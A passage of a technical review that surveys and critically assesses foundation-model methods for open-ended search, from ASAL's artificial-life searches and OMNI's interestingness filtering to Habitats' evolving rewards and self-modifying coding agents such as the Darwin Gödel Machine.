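### What the search found

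Kumar and colleagues applied the open-endedness objective only to Life-like automata, which have few enough possible rules to test all 262,144. They ran each rule from 256 random starting grids for 2,048 steps. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. The best-scoring rules produced patterns that neither stabilized nor became disordered, and they were close together on a map of the embeddings.

The Game of Life's place in the top 5% is reassuring, because researchers have long used the game to study how complexity arises from simple rules. But the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, so this is quite a weak check.

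They did not run the open-endedness search in Lenia or Boids because preliminary experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. They left out neural cellular automata because they suspected these were too expressive and might produce variety without meaningful structure. So although ASAL works with many substrates, the evidence that its open-endedness score finds good simulations comes from only one substrate, which was small enough to check exhaustively. It is unclear how well an optimiser would do with this score in a space too large to enumerate.

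In Lenia, the illumination search found many forms that Kumar and colleagues say nobody had seen before, resembling microscope images of cells and bacteria. In Boids, it rediscovered flocking and found groups that snaked or circled. Kumar and colleagues arranged these simulations in an atlas, with similar-looking ones next to each other.

"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" tests how much the embedding matters by repeating the illumination search in Lenia and Boids with two alternatives to CLIP: DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and a simple pixel-based representation. CLIP's results seemed slightly more diverse to a human eye than DINOv2's, and both were clearly better than the pixel version. The comparison was mainly visual, so it is stronger evidence for the large gap between the models and pixels than for the small gap between the two models.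 DINOv2 also cannot be used for the target objective, because it has no text embeddings.

Kumar and colleagues also compared CLIP's score with a pixel score by plotting the paths of two automata, one chosen by each score. The automaton chosen by CLIP's score wandered further than even the Game of Life, while the one chosen by the pixel score converged. This comparison is partly circular because they drew the paths in CLIP's own embedding space, where an automaton selected for variety according to CLIP would naturally look more varied.

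The embeddings have uses besides search. In one Lenia simulation, the embedding's rapid change ended when the pattern appeared to settle, so a program could use this as a signal to stop. Kumar and colleagues also varied the settings of the Particle Life caterpillar one at a time and measured how much the match with the prompt changed. The strength of the interaction between green and yellow particles mattered most and was critical for forming the caterpillar.

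### Letting a second model choose the targets

A person who writes all the prompts beforehand cannot respond to an unexpected pattern that appears during the search. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ASAL++, which adds a second model to propose the targets. A person supplies the first prompt, and ASAL searches for a Lenia simulation that matches it. Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, then receives a video of the result and suggests the next target. It is instructed to treat the earlier prompts as niches that evolution has already explored and to propose a bold new direction. ASAL then continues from the best settings it has found.

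Baid and colleagues tried two versions. In *Evolved Supervised Targets* (EST), each new simulation has to match only the newest prompt. In *Evolved Temporal Targets* (ETT), it has to match all the prompts so far, in sequence. They started from nine prompts, including "a microbe", "a monkey" and "a pepperoni pizza", and ran eight rounds from each. Their open-endedness score is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier frame, so a higher score is better here.

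| | Newest target only (EST) | All targets in order (ETT) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Average change from first to last simulation | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Starting prompts with a higher score at the end | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

These effects are small. A score of 0.052 corresponds to an angle of roughly 19 degrees between a frame and its closest predecessor. EST improved a little on its own first round, which is ASAL with a prompt written by a person, while ETT made no clear difference. EST's gain might not come from Gemma-3's suggestions. By the last round the program had been optimising for eight times as long as in the first, and Baid and colleagues did not run a comparison that spent the extra time on prompts from another source.

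The score also misses variety between successive simulations, because it only measures variety within one. EST seems to be best at producing this variety, and its successive simulations often looked completely different from each other. In one run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple glider from the first round had vanished by the second, and later rounds looked nothing like earlier ones. ETT runs were more continuous. One went from a microbe to clusters of microbes and then to clusters that moved, which is closer to the idea of building on stepping stones.

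However, ETT often got stuck. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds. Each new prompt also had less influence as the list grew longer, so the simulations began to look alike. Sometimes the pattern died out.

Baid and colleagues also noticed that Gemma-3 kept suggesting biological themes, such as "pulsating bioluminescence" after "a pepperoni pizza". They suspect that its training data associate Lenia with cells and cellular automata. Lenia also tends to produce round shapes, so it is hard to tell how much of the sameness comes from the model and how much from the substrate. They suggest trying larger models and more expressive substrates, and using MAP-Elites to collect a wide archive of simulations.

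### Combining embeddings with other measures

Some later work uses embeddings for only part of the score. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated worlds in which several neural cellular automata compete for territory on one grid. Each automaton keeps learning during the simulation to occupy more space. Without intervention, these worlds tend to stop changing, dissolve into noise or end up dominated by one automaton. Berdica and colleagues evolve a population of 30 worlds and periodically replace the lowest scorers with altered copies of the highest scorers.

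A world's score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from ordinary novelty search, with an archive and a hand-written description of behaviour. The description includes each automaton's average share of territory, how much that share varies and how often cells change owner. The second term uses DINOv2 embeddings of the worlds' images. At each sampled moment, the program measures the cosine distance from a world's embedding to every other world's and takes the median.

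If two worlds are identical to each other but unlike the other 28, both get a high median distance, whereas ASAL's illumination objective, which compares each world with its nearest neighbour, would count each as a duplicate. The archive gives some protection against repetition because it also keeps worlds that are no longer in the population.

Over 500 rounds, the search produced spirals, gliders, shape-shifting blobs and clusters that sent out small groups of cells to settle elsewhere. The same substrate produced mostly noise with the default settings and some regular cycles with random settings. Neither comparison removed DINOv2 from the score, so they do not show how much it contributed to the variety. Berdica and colleagues warn that DINOv2 may introduce a human bias towards natural images into how the search measures novelty. The same concern applies to ASAL, because a model trained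 on photographs may group together unfamiliar patterns that differ in important ways.

### What the score leaves out

ASAL's score depends only on the rendered image, so differences that do not appear in the image cannot affect it. Each cell in a neural cellular automaton holds a list of numbers, and the renderer turns only some of this information into colour. Two simulations could therefore look the same but work differently. Similarly, a cell that faded away while two others formed elsewhere could satisfy the prompts "one cell" and "two cells" just as well as a cell that divided. Anyone who wants to claim that a simulation shows self-replication, or that the self-replication is emergent, has to examine how the simulation works.

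CLIP can also easily miss motion, because it receives one still image at a time. A flock circling clockwise can look almost the same in a still image as one circling anticlockwise. Kumar et al. and Baid et al. both suggest using models that take video as input. These might detect motion, but they still could not detect anything the renderer leaves out.

Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested this more directly by running all 262,144 Life-like rules and looking for patterns that multiplied. Such patterns appeared under 20,152 rules, or 7.69%. In a stricter test, Yin isolated a pattern, checked that it could copy itself, and deleted single cells to see whether the copying stopped. Yin estimated from a sample that 1.56% of all rules would pass this test. The rank correlation between the looser test and ASAL's open-endedness score was −0.002. The lack of correlation makes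 some sense, since a grid filling up with copies of one shape may look repetitive.

Yin concludes that self-replication is independent of the visual variety that embeddings capture. That may be too strong, because the looser test is sensitive to its settings. When Yin ran it for twice as long, about 66% of a sample of rules that had failed now passed. Errors in the labels would tend to hide any correlation. A rank correlation can also miss some patterns, such as replicating rules sitting mostly in the middle of the ranking. Still, these results give no sign that ASAL's score would help a researcher find self-replication, even though many people would consider self-replication one of the most interesting things an automaton can do.

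Embedding distance also has the same weakness as older distance formulas, in that it measures how different patterns are and not how good they are. The Innovation Engine used the classifier's confidence as a crude measure of quality, which pushed each image to become a better example of some class. ASAL's open-endedness and illumination objectives have no such term. They give the same score to two patterns that are equally far from their neighbours, even if one moves and repairs itself and the other is an odd-looking smear. Better embeddings would reduce the number of trivial differences, but someone looking through an atlas of thousands of Lenia patterns would still have to decide which ones to examine further.

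## Asking a language model which tasks are interesting

A language model can help decide which candidates to pursue if someone can describe them in words. That is easy for training tasks, which usually come with a short description such as "collect wood". Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) to choose tasks for agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a numerical reward.

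The agent practises one task at a time and earns a reward for completing it. Practice time is limited, so the system must decide how often to assign each task. It uses a formula to estimate which tasks the agent can currently learn, and a language model to decide which of these are interesting. Zhang and colleagues call a foundation model used this way a *model of interestingness*.

### Finding what the agent can learn

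*Learning progress* is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. It is close to zero for tasks that the agent always fails and for tasks that it has already mastered, so it picks out the ones in between. OMNI estimates it in four steps:

1. From time to time, the program tests the agent on every task. It rescales the success rate so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.
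2. It keeps two running averages of this score. One follows recent results closely, and the other lags behind.
3. It passes both averages through a function that stretches the differences between low success rates.
4. It subtracts one result from the other and ignores the sign.

With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the function simplifies to

$$f(p)=\frac{9p}{1+8p}$$

Suppose the two averages for a task are 0.2 and 0.1. The function turns them into about 0.69 and 0.5, so the learning progress is 0.19. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.8, the learning progress is only about 0.015. A ten-point gain therefore counts about 13 times as much on a task the agent rarely completes as on one it usually completes. The program ignores the sign of the difference, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

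High learning progress does not rule out tedious tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, once the agent can collect one.

### Removing the boring tasks

OMNI filters out such repeats by sorting the tasks into an interesting set and a boring set. The program first puts the task with the highest success rate into the interesting set. It then prompts the language model to identify which of the remaining tasks are boring, given that the agent can do this one well. If the task is "collect wood", the model should mark "collect 2 wood" up to "collect 10 wood" as boring. The program then adds the most successful task that is still unsorted, perhaps "place table", to the interesting set and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task is sorted. The model only has to assess whether a task adds much to the ones already in the interesting set, not whether it is interesting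 in itself.

The program then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Here is an example with three tasks:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | After the model's verdict | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place table | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 0.666 |
| Collect 2 wood (boring) | 0.4 | 0.0004 | about 0.0007 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 0.333 |

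The boring task falls from two draws in five to about one in 1,500. The other two tasks keep their ratio of two to one, so learning progress still ranks the tasks that the model marks as interesting. If the model wrongly marks a good task as boring, that task almost disappears from training.

### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI mainly in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added two kinds of distraction. There were 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones in larger numbers, and 1,023 tasks that stood for things far beyond the agent's ability. The agent could never succeed at these, because Zhang and colleagues simply fixed its success rate on them at zero. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians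 over ten runs of 100 million steps each:

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| By OMNI | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

Random sampling is a very weak baseline because about nine in ten of the tasks it picked were impossible, so it is more useful to compare OMNI with learning progress alone. OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks than agents trained with learning progress alone, roughly 68 against 46, although they hardly ever trained on those tasks directly. This is probably because the harder tasks in Crafter require the agent to repeat the easier ones. For example, an agent trying to make a stone pickaxe gets plenty of practice at collecting wood.

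In BabyAI, a grid of small rooms containing coloured objects, a task is a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The agents learned 1 of the 1,364 tasks with random sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. Even with OMNI, the average success rate over all the tasks was below 1%.

The designers decided in advance what counted as boring and more or less told the model. The Crafter prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained three worked examples, including one that marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as not interesting for an agent that could already collect wood. The BabyAI prompt for GPT-4 likewise included examples that marked recombinations of instructions the agent had mastered as not interesting. Zhang and colleagues also compared OMNI with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that applied their own categories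 perfectly, and found almost no difference in performance. This shows that the model could apply their rule and that the rule helped the agent learn. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a good sense of interestingness of its own. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) says that systems of this kind use a model's judgments of interestingness without comparing them with what people select.

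In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues added synonymous tasks such as "gather wood", which had the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people would. But the agent did not understand English. Its input only recorded which words the task contained, so it had to learn that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone, while the oracle, which counted the synonyms as interesting, reached 389. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to explain that the agent had no prior knowledge of language, OMNI reached 393.

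The model's first answers were sensible for a human learner but wrong for this one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raised the same worry more generally, doubting that a language model could judge what an artificial learner should study next. The prompt was easy to correct, but only because the oracle's better score revealed a problem, and in most open-ended searches nobody can write an oracle.

### From choosing tasks to inventing them

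Choosing tasks from a list is of limited use if few of them are interesting. Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-4 invent tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. They told it which tasks the agent could and could not do, and asked for three new ones, each with code to check for success. If the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick anything up, GPT-4 might suggest picking up the knife. Agents trained this way learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 using learning progress and none using random sampling. A task now counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 60% of the time.

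The kitchen test is weaker evidence about interestingness than the Crafter test. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten kitchen states in sequence and were mostly too hard. Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had produced. A model that proposed easy, sensible tasks would have done well on this measure even if nobody found them interesting.

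Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, took the idea further by letting language models write the simulated world as well as the task. Their system repeats the following loop:

1. **Archive.** The program keeps every task that an agent has learned or failed to learn, starting from three tasks written by people. It picks one at random and retrieves the most similar others.
2. **Task generator.** A language model reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be both interesting and learnable.
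3. **Environment code.** A language model turns the description into a Python program that defines the world, the reward, the end of each attempt and a test for success. If the program does not run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. **Second interestingness check.** A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the program throws the task away.
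5. **Training.** An agent practises the task, starting from the skills of an agent that has already solved a similar one.
6. **Success check.** The program runs the test for success. If the agent has failed, the language model may rewrite the environment, for instance to make it easier. After a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The generator receives only part of the archive because the models of the time could not process all of it at once, so the second check catches some repeats that the generator could not have detected. Faldor and colleagues compare this with research, where people get ideas from a few papers and then search the wider literature to see whether those ideas are new. They retrieve similar tasks so that the generator can use them as stepping stones. They also suggest that giving the generator only part of the archive might help creativity,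 though they did not test this.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced

Training is slow, so for their longest run Faldor and colleagues skipped it and assumed that the agent solved every task. Over 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code would not run, the system came up with tasks quite different from the three it started with. Those three had no moving objects, but later tasks had moving platforms, buttons, levers and obstacles. Some groups of tasks involved kicking a ball into a goal, delivering objects or crossing difficult ground.

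The run shows which tasks the models could generate, but not whether an agent could learn them. In one task, the robot had to clear a construction site by sorting bricks, scrap metal and planks into three bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. The imaginative description has the robot pick up one piece at a time, but the robot could only wait, drive forwards or backwards, turn and jump. The code that would have trained the agent sets a different and rather simpler task. The bins are solid blocks, and a brick counts as placed if the robot has touched it and it then touches the right block. A robot could therefore have passed by pushing everything against the right blocks and returning to its starting point.

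Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second interestingness check rejected 1. One agent learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments, and an agent that started with the first agent's skills learned to cross it. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the system produced an easier one with fewer obstacles. The system judged success using the generated tests, which agreed with human viewers 72.7% of the time.

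To find out which parts of the system mattered, Faldor and colleagues removed them one at a time. Starting from an existing agent's skills raised the median success rate to 63.2%, from 36.8% for agents that started from scratch with the same amount of training, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Three other changes affected the number of tasks learned:

| Version | Tasks learned in the run shown |
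|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Generator did not see failed tasks | 7 |
| Generator saw random tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Prompt did not ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

These results come from individual runs, so the exact numbers mean little, but it is striking that a model asked only for interesting tasks produced nothing that the agents could learn. In the prompt for that version, the researchers wrote that an interesting task should be novel, useful to people and fun to watch, and they recommended real life and video games as inspiration. The meaning of "interesting" therefore came partly from the researchers and not only from the model's training data.

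### Scoring progress with the same kind of judge

Faldor and colleagues tested the archive and the interestingness judgements more systematically with two control versions. One had no archive. The other still requested learnable tasks but not interesting ones, and skipped the second check. They first compared how varied the tasks were in long runs without training. They embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. According to their statistical test, the full system filled significantly more cells than either control. The reported significance deserves little weight, however, because they had only three runs per version. With so few runs, the exact form of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other.

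For the runs with training, they adapted a measure called ANNECS, short for Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved, which came from *Enhanced POET*. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It was neither too easy nor too hard for the agents when the system created it.
- The system eventually solved it.

ANNECS does not measure whether an environment is worth solving, so a system could keep raising its score by generating slightly longer bridges. Faldor and colleagues therefore proposed ANNECS-OMNI, which adds a third condition, that a foundation model classifies the new task as interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored higher than both controls, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

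Scoring the full system with ANNECS-OMNI is partly circular, because the system selects tasks that a foundation model rates as interesting, and the metric then counts tasks that a foundation model rates as interesting. Suppose two systems each create and solve 20 tasks of suitable difficulty. System A has already discarded the tasks that the model rates as dull, so the model rates 19 of its 20 tasks as interesting. System B has not used a model to select tasks, and the model rates 10 of its tasks as interesting. Both have an ANNECS of 20, but their ANNECS-OMNI scores are 19 and 10. The difference shows that A's tasks match the model's ratings, as A was designed to ensure. If the model overrated rainbow-coloured bridges, a system that produced many different ones would also score well.

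ANNECS-OMNI can detect some kinds of stagnation, because the agents still have to solve the tasks and a system that kept producing obvious copies would stop gaining points. But it does not measure whether the model's judgements of what is interesting are any good. For that, researchers would need people's ratings or evidence that the tasks made agents more capable in some other way. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and say they have no evidence of wider ability. They describe the steadily rising score as a new high point for the field, which seems too generous for such short runs.

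Zhang and colleagues had already warned that Goodhart's law also applies to models of interestingness. For example, if developers trained a task generator to get high ratings from the model, those ratings might eventually become a poor sign of whether a task is interesting. The researchers proposed updating the model regularly with ratings from people, but this would bring back some of the human effort that the method was meant to save.

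### Giving the model a smaller role

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC used models that are now several generations old. Newer models can read much longer archives and write more reliable code, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. Which decisions to leave to the model, and what should check them, are still open questions.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model more narrowly, applying the idea of MAP-Elites to writing such as stories and poems. The program fills a grid with different kinds of text. A language model writes variations, and a model's ratings determine each text's quality and its cell in the grid. Faldor and colleagues class it with methods that rely on a fixed archive and hand-picked characteristics, in contrast to OMNI-EPIC, whose archive can keep growing.

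Some later work has a language model invent tasks but uses a formula to select them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) trains an agent for Craftax, a large survival game that agents find very hard to learn directly. A language model writes easier or more focused levels as code. The program then prioritises levels with high *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Learnability is simpler to compute than learning progress because it does not require a history of results. But a level that depended on a coin toss would always have the highest possible score, even though the agent could learn nothing from it.

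The program requests a new level based on one that the agent usually passes but whose existing variations are all still too hard, so it keeps searching for intermediate steps. Mitsides and colleagues also found that they had to give the agent a large bonus for reaching a level's goal. Without it, the agent ignored the goal and collected the game's easy rewards, for example by eating. The model then had no way to distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent had not pursued. With the bonus, the system scored 17% higher on average than the best earlier method and won some late-game fights that the other methods never won.

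This system has a fixed target, so it is not open-ended in the sense used for POET or OMNI-EPIC. But the target lets Mitsides and colleagues measure whether the invented levels helped by testing the agent on the real game, without relying on a model's judgement.

Leaving more of the decisions to the model has had mixed results. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that had to set its own goals. The agent often repeated tasks, and small choices in the prompt affected what it did. The paper concludes that language models would need specific training to set their own goals well. Giving the judge more information may also help. Zhang and colleagues suggested using models that can see, which might notice that a robot is very close to peeling an egg even though its success rate is still zero. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies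 with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, using models to inspect what trained agents do.

### Evolving rewards in Habitats

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use language models to invent objectives for agents but let the agents' behaviour decide which ones survive. The simulated world stays the same throughout the run. What evolves is a population of reward functions, small programs that specify how many points the agent gets for each action. Each reward function has its own *policy*, the trained controller that chooses the agent's actions. One generation works as follows:

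1. The program trains a new policy for each new reward function.
2. It tests every policy on every reward function. For each reward function, it rescales the scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.
3. A reward function survives only if no other policy does better on it than its own, and if its own policy also beats random actions.
4. A language model called the Planner reads the results. It decides how many new reward functions to create, chooses up to three parents for each and writes a short instruction.
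5. A language model called the Mutator turns each instruction into code.

A small invented example shows how the selection works. The rows are policies and the columns are reward functions:

| | Reward for running | Reward for crawling | Reward for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy trained to crawl | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Policy trained to jump | 0 | 0 | 1 |

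The running policy is better at the crawling objective than the policy trained for it, so the crawling objective disappears from the population. Crawling may have sounded different from running, but it did not lead to a useful new skill. The Planner is also given two summary numbers. *Specialist quality* is the average score of the policies on their own objectives, here (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or about 0.93. *Behavioural diversity* is the average cosine distance between the rows, here about 0.61. If quality is high but diversity is low, the Planner is instructed to try something radically different.

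Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on a card game with no set rules and on three simulated bodies, including a hopping leg and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared it with Direct Mutation, a version without the Planner, and with Independent Generation, a version that wrote each reward function without reference to any parent. They ran each method three times in each environment.

| | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
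|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural diversity at the end | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Specialist quality at the end | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New card tasks: win rate after 5,000 episodes | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| New card tasks: win rate after 10,000 episodes | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| New card tasks: win rate after 20,000 episodes | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

The diversity scores are not on a common scale, because each method calculated them using its own reward functions. The win rates come from a fairer comparison, a *held-out test*, meaning one that played no part in selection during the search. Before the search began, Bolouri and colleagues set aside ten card tasks, such as playing cards in ascending order. For each method, they trained a controller to switch between 15 of the final policies. They then compared the controller's score on each task with the score of a policy trained from scratch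 for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win.

After 10,000 episodes, Habitats was ahead of both alternatives, but it led Direct Mutation by less than one task in ten. On five of the ten tasks, Habitats and the policy trained from scratch both scored exactly 10 points in every run. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to evolve the 15 policies, which would be worthwhile only if somebody reused them many times. Still, this test avoids the circularity of ANNECS-OMNI because it doesn't use a language model to judge whether the results are interesting.

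The search produced a good variety of behaviour. Some cheetahs crawled on their bellies and others jumped on the spot. In the card game, early objectives required cards in ascending order, and later ones combined several conditions, such as a peak-shaped pattern made only of prime numbers. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle outperformed the specialists for four other objectives and replaced them. The population became less varied until the Planner and Mutator introduced new kinds of objectives.

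The prompts contained quite strong hints, although Bolouri and colleagues say that such behaviours emerged without a target behaviour. Their main illustration is a cheetah that gallops backwards, and the description of the cheetah environment given to both models lists "running backward" as an example of an interesting objective. The description of the hopping leg suggests hopping as high as possible, which one of the evolved policies learned to do. The belly crawl and many of the card puzzles are better evidence of invention, since the prompts did not suggest them so directly.

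The choice of language model also mattered. In the card game, Gemini 4 Argon produced 62% more behavioural diversity than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Bolouri and colleagues take this as a sign that Habitats will improve as language models do. But Gemini 3.8 Flash produced less diversity than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer models did not always do better, at least with three runs per model.

Habitats has bounded environments and runs, so Bolouri and colleagues do not claim that it is open-ended without limit. It changes only what the agents try to achieve, while the policies' structure and training method stay fixed within each environment. Different objectives might suit different kinds of agents, and Bolouri and colleagues suggest evolving objectives and agents together.

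## Searching for new agent designs

Other researchers do the reverse of Habitats by fixing the goal and searching for better agents. The goal is usually a high score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks. An agent here is a language model plus the program around it, which contains the prompts, the tools the model can use (such as a file editor) and the control flow, or order of the steps. A simple agent passes a question to the model and returns the answer. A more elaborate one might request five answers, have the model criticise and revise each one, and then pick the best.

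The search usually changes only this program. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same because retraining a large model for every candidate would be far too expensive. Since the program is ordinary code, another language model can write it and people can read it.

A model's judgement of what is interesting can enter such a search through the instruction to the designing model, the rule for keeping designs, or the score that picks parents and winners. OMNI-EPIC uses the first two by prompting for interesting tasks and later filtering out dull ones. ANNECS-OMNI uses the judgement in a score. The choice matters because a designing model may not follow an instruction as intended, whereas a rule for keeping designs permanently removes those that fail it. Searches for agent designs have mostly selected on benchmark scores, and interestingness plays a smaller part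 in them than their descriptions might suggest.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one language model write new agents in Python. Their method, Meta Agent Search, works as follows:

1. The archive starts with several agents that people designed, each with its score. One of them, *chain of thought*, simply asks the model to reason step by step before answering.
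2. The designing model reads the whole archive, explains its next idea and writes the code.
3. It reviews its own work twice. In the first review, it can replace the idea if it does not find it interesting compared with the archive.
4. The program tests the new agent on a set of questions. If the code crashes, the designing model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive.

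Hu and colleagues prompt the designing model to maximise the score "by proposing interestingly new agents" and to consider interestingness when it reviews its own idea. The archive keeps every agent that reaches it, interesting or not. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without these requests, so their results cannot show whether asking for interesting designs helped.

They ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the designer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the agents. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions that the search had not used:

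| | Reading | Mathematics | General knowledge | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent designed by people | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Search over prompts only | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive at the start | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large. Those in general knowledge and science are about as big as the margin of error, perhaps because GPT-3.5 lacked knowledge that no program around it could supply. In mathematics, the search did much better when it started with no examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the examples narrowed the range of ideas the designing model tried.

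On ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, the search seemed to use earlier designs as stepping stones. In round 3 it found a design that wrote several solutions, refined them and combined the best. Ideas for giving feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. They didn't score highly at first, but the best agent combined them. That agent writes five candidate programs for each puzzle and has the model comment on them in several roles, including an "Efficiency Expert" and a "Readability Expert".

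In the published code, the agent splits these comments into single words, removes duplicates, supposedly to avoid redundancy, and passes the rest in arbitrary order to the model that revises the programs. Hu and colleagues credit the agent's success to its elaborate feedback, but simpler steps, such as discarding programs that fail all of a puzzle's examples, may have contributed more. The agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best agent designed by people. The 13.7% is probably slightly inflated, because Hu and colleagues picked their top three ARC agents by their scores on those same test puzzles.

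There is fairly good evidence that the agents transfer within mathematics. The best agent found on one mathematics benchmark scored 69.5% on another, where the best human design scored 43.6%. The top three mathematics agents also beat the human designs at reading, with the best scoring 71.9 against 65.8. In general knowledge, only one of the three beat the best human design, by about one point, and in science all three did slightly worse than the best human design.

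Hu and colleagues also tested the three ARC agents with other language models. With Claude Sonnet, one of them reached 48.3%, while the other two did about as well as the best human design, which scored 39.3%. A single run of the search cost about $300 to $500.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, the model that designs the agents never changes, however good its designs become. A *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would avoid this limit by rewriting itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its agent edits software, including its own code, so an agent that gets better at fixing other programs should also get better at improving itself.

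Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

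Zhang and colleagues compare their method to algorithms that keep an artifact "if it is interestingly new", but their archive kept every child that could edit code, whether or not it was new or better than its parent. About half of the children met this condition.

The choice of parents depends on the benchmark score and on a count of offspring. An agent with score $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

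$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the chance of being picked is proportional to this weight. Suppose the archive holds two agents. One solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other solves only 30% but has no children, so its weight is about 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to become the next parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", although it does not measure novelty. A child almost identical to its parent would get the full bonus.

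The search ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The same agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2%. This is still a clear gain, but the lower score suggests that selection had favoured agents suited to those 50 tasks.

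Zhang and colleagues also tested three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These results support keeping old designs available. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, and a search that followed only the highest scorer would probably have abandoned the lineage there. But the comparison gave each version the same number of rounds, not the same budget. One SWE-bench run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version in which the original agent made every change and the version that always modified the latest working agent each cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues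 repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but did not report repeated runs on SWE-bench.

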